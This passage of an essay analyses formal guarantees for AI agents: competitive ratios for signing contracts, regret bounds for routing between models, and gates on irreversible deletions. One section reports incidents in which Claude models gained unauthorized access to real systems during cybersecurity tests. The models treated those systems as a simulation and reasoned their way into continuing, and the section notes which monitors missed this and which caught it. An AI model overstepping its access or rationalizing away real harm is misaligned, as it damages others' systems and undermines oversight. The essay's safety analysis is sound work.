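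### What goes wrong when the clauses swap yardsticks

A company that looked only at worst-case regret would have no reason to wait before signing the contract, because signing in any month from the first to the twelfth has the same worst-case gap of 11 fees. A hard rule against signing without approval could be worse. If nobody answers the agent's request, it keeps paying monthly indefinitely, and after five years it has spent 60 fees when 12 would have been enough.

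A competitive ratio is just as unhelpful for choosing a model. Suppose all eight models fail on 100 of the tasks, and the best single model fails on 500. A router with a regret of 102 fails on about 602. That is close to the best single model's total but six times that of the offline optimum, which picks a successful model whenever there is one. A company that insisted on a ratio of 1.92 would reject this router, though no router could guarantee that ratio for every sequence of tasks. A rule that dropped any model after its first failure would probably eliminate all eight within a hundred tasks if each failed 5% of the time.

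Regret bounds and competitive ratios both permit deletions that the clause should prevent. If losing an archive counts as one unit, a regret bound of 102 allows the agent to lose 102 more archives than the best fixed choice would. Counting each archive as 1,000 units allows the same number of losses, because the bound in Hedge's theorem scales with the largest possible loss and grows to 102,000. A competitive ratio fails because the optimum loses no archives. Only the additive constant then limits the agent's losses, so the agent can still lose an archive if the constant is at least as large as the loss of one.

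Expected cost at least gives an answer, but the answer depends heavily on the value assigned to the archive. Suppose asking a person costs 0.05 units. If the archive is valued at 1,000 units, acting alone has an expected cost of 0.01 units per action, so the agent should never ask. If it is valued at 10,000 units, the agent should ask every time. Someone who is sure of the value can accept either answer, including the 9.5% risk that comes with never asking.

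The clauses can also interfere with each other. If the second clause counts a task blocked by the deletion rule as a failure, Hedge will shift towards models that attempt fewer deletions, which may be welcome, or towards models that achieve the same effect in ways the rule does not detect. The scoring should exclude blocked tasks, or a person should review which models gain weight because of them.

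### An agent that misjudges whether its actions are real

The third clause works only if something other than the agent decides when it applies. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 2026) had covered three of the cases, and the company at first regarded them as closer to operational failures. It later concluded that the models had been reckless in pursuing their tasks and had shown biased reasoning, reading the evidence in ways that justified continuing.

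In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same tool outputs without the preceding context were much more likely to recognize that the systems were real. In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

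An agent that mistakes the real world for a simulation will classify none of its actions as irrevocable. If the agent decides which deletions are real, the third clause will never apply when it matters most. The theorems about asking a mentor have the same weakness, because they require the agent to recognise unfamiliar situations. A gate should therefore base its decision on the tool, its arguments and the destination, and ignore the agent's account of what is happening. Anthropic found that monitors reading the model's reasoning after the fact would have missed this incident, because they also classified the reasoning as sound. Its newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour in tests.

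Moving the decision outside the agent does not solve every problem, because a proof about a wrapper assumes that engineers have installed it as described. The isolated test network was also a safeguard around the model, and it was the first thing to fail.

### Agents that share a commitment

A company may run several agents that could share one contract. *Competitive Algorithms for Multi-Agent Ski-Rental Problems* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies a group in which each member can pay as it goes, buy individually, or join the others in a cheaper group purchase. Suppose five agents use the data service, an individual contract costs 12 monthly fees, and a group contract costs 30. If all five are still active, the group should sign in month 6, when their total payments reach 30 monthly fees.

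The right time to sign the group contract changes as agents finish their work. If one agent stops after two months, the rule with the best overall ratio signs in month 7, when all payments, including the two fees from the agent that left, total 30. Another rule counts only the active agents and waits until each has paid 7.5 fees. This rule has the best ratio for the remaining agents' situation and for each agent that cares only about its own costs. If three agents leave early, a group contract would cost the other two 15 each, so under this second rule they keep paying monthly and buy individually in month 12.

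In most cases the best policy has every agent act at the same time. An exception is when all of them need the service for equally long. For this case, without a group contract, Wang and colleagues cite a result by Meng and colleagues in which a large number of agents lower their joint competitive ratio to about 1.58 by staggering their purchases. No agent chooses at random, but staggering the dates has the same effect on the group's total cost as picking a random buying day has on one skier's average cost.

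These guarantees assume that every agent follows the rule. Agents with separate owners may not follow it, and each then has to guess what the others will do. *On multiagent online problems with predictions* (2025) gives an algorithm for an agent that has forecasts of its own needs and of the other agents' behaviour. A parameter λ sets how much the agent trusts the forecast of its own needs, with the same trade-off between consistency and robustness as in the single-agent ski-rental problem. According to the paper, agents might exploit such predictions strategically.

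Agents can save money by sharing a contract, but giving more of them access to the same irreplaceable files only increases the risk of losing those files. If each action has a 0.00001 chance of causing a disaster, one agent taking 10,000 actions has a 9.5% chance of causing at least one, and ten such agents together have a 63% chance. A limit on this risk has to cover the whole group, because the company could lose the files even if every agent stayed within its own limit.

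### Whether the framework helps or misleads

The best argument for these guarantees is that they don't require anyone to understand the model. Hedge's bound holds for every sequence of losses, so the company can replace one of its eight models halfway through and keep the same guarantee without a new proof. A theorem about a particular model's behaviour, if anyone had one, might not hold after the next update. To write the clauses, the company also has to find out things it would need to know anyway, such as what a reversal costs and which files have a backup. The impossibility results are useful too. Once a company knows that no planner can satisfy a revised instruction after an irreversible step, it can move that step to the end of the job.

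The first objection to these guarantees is that they cover very little. An agent could stay within 1.92 times the optimal fees and have no regret over its choice of model while breaking into another company's systems, because neither clause includes that as a cost. Readers may take two precise figures as evidence that someone has examined the whole agent. Regret also has its usual limits, since all eight models may share a flaw and the agent's answers may change the tasks it gets later.

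A defender could answer that every partial specification has this problem, and that a proved limit on spending is better than none. That seems right for the contract, and for the choice of model when the company can score every answer. It is much less convincing for deletions. There, the protection comes from backups, access rights and a person who reads the request, and the theory mainly shows that a good average is not enough. The specification is most likely to mislead if the company reports the first two figures and leaves out the list of actions that no clause covers.
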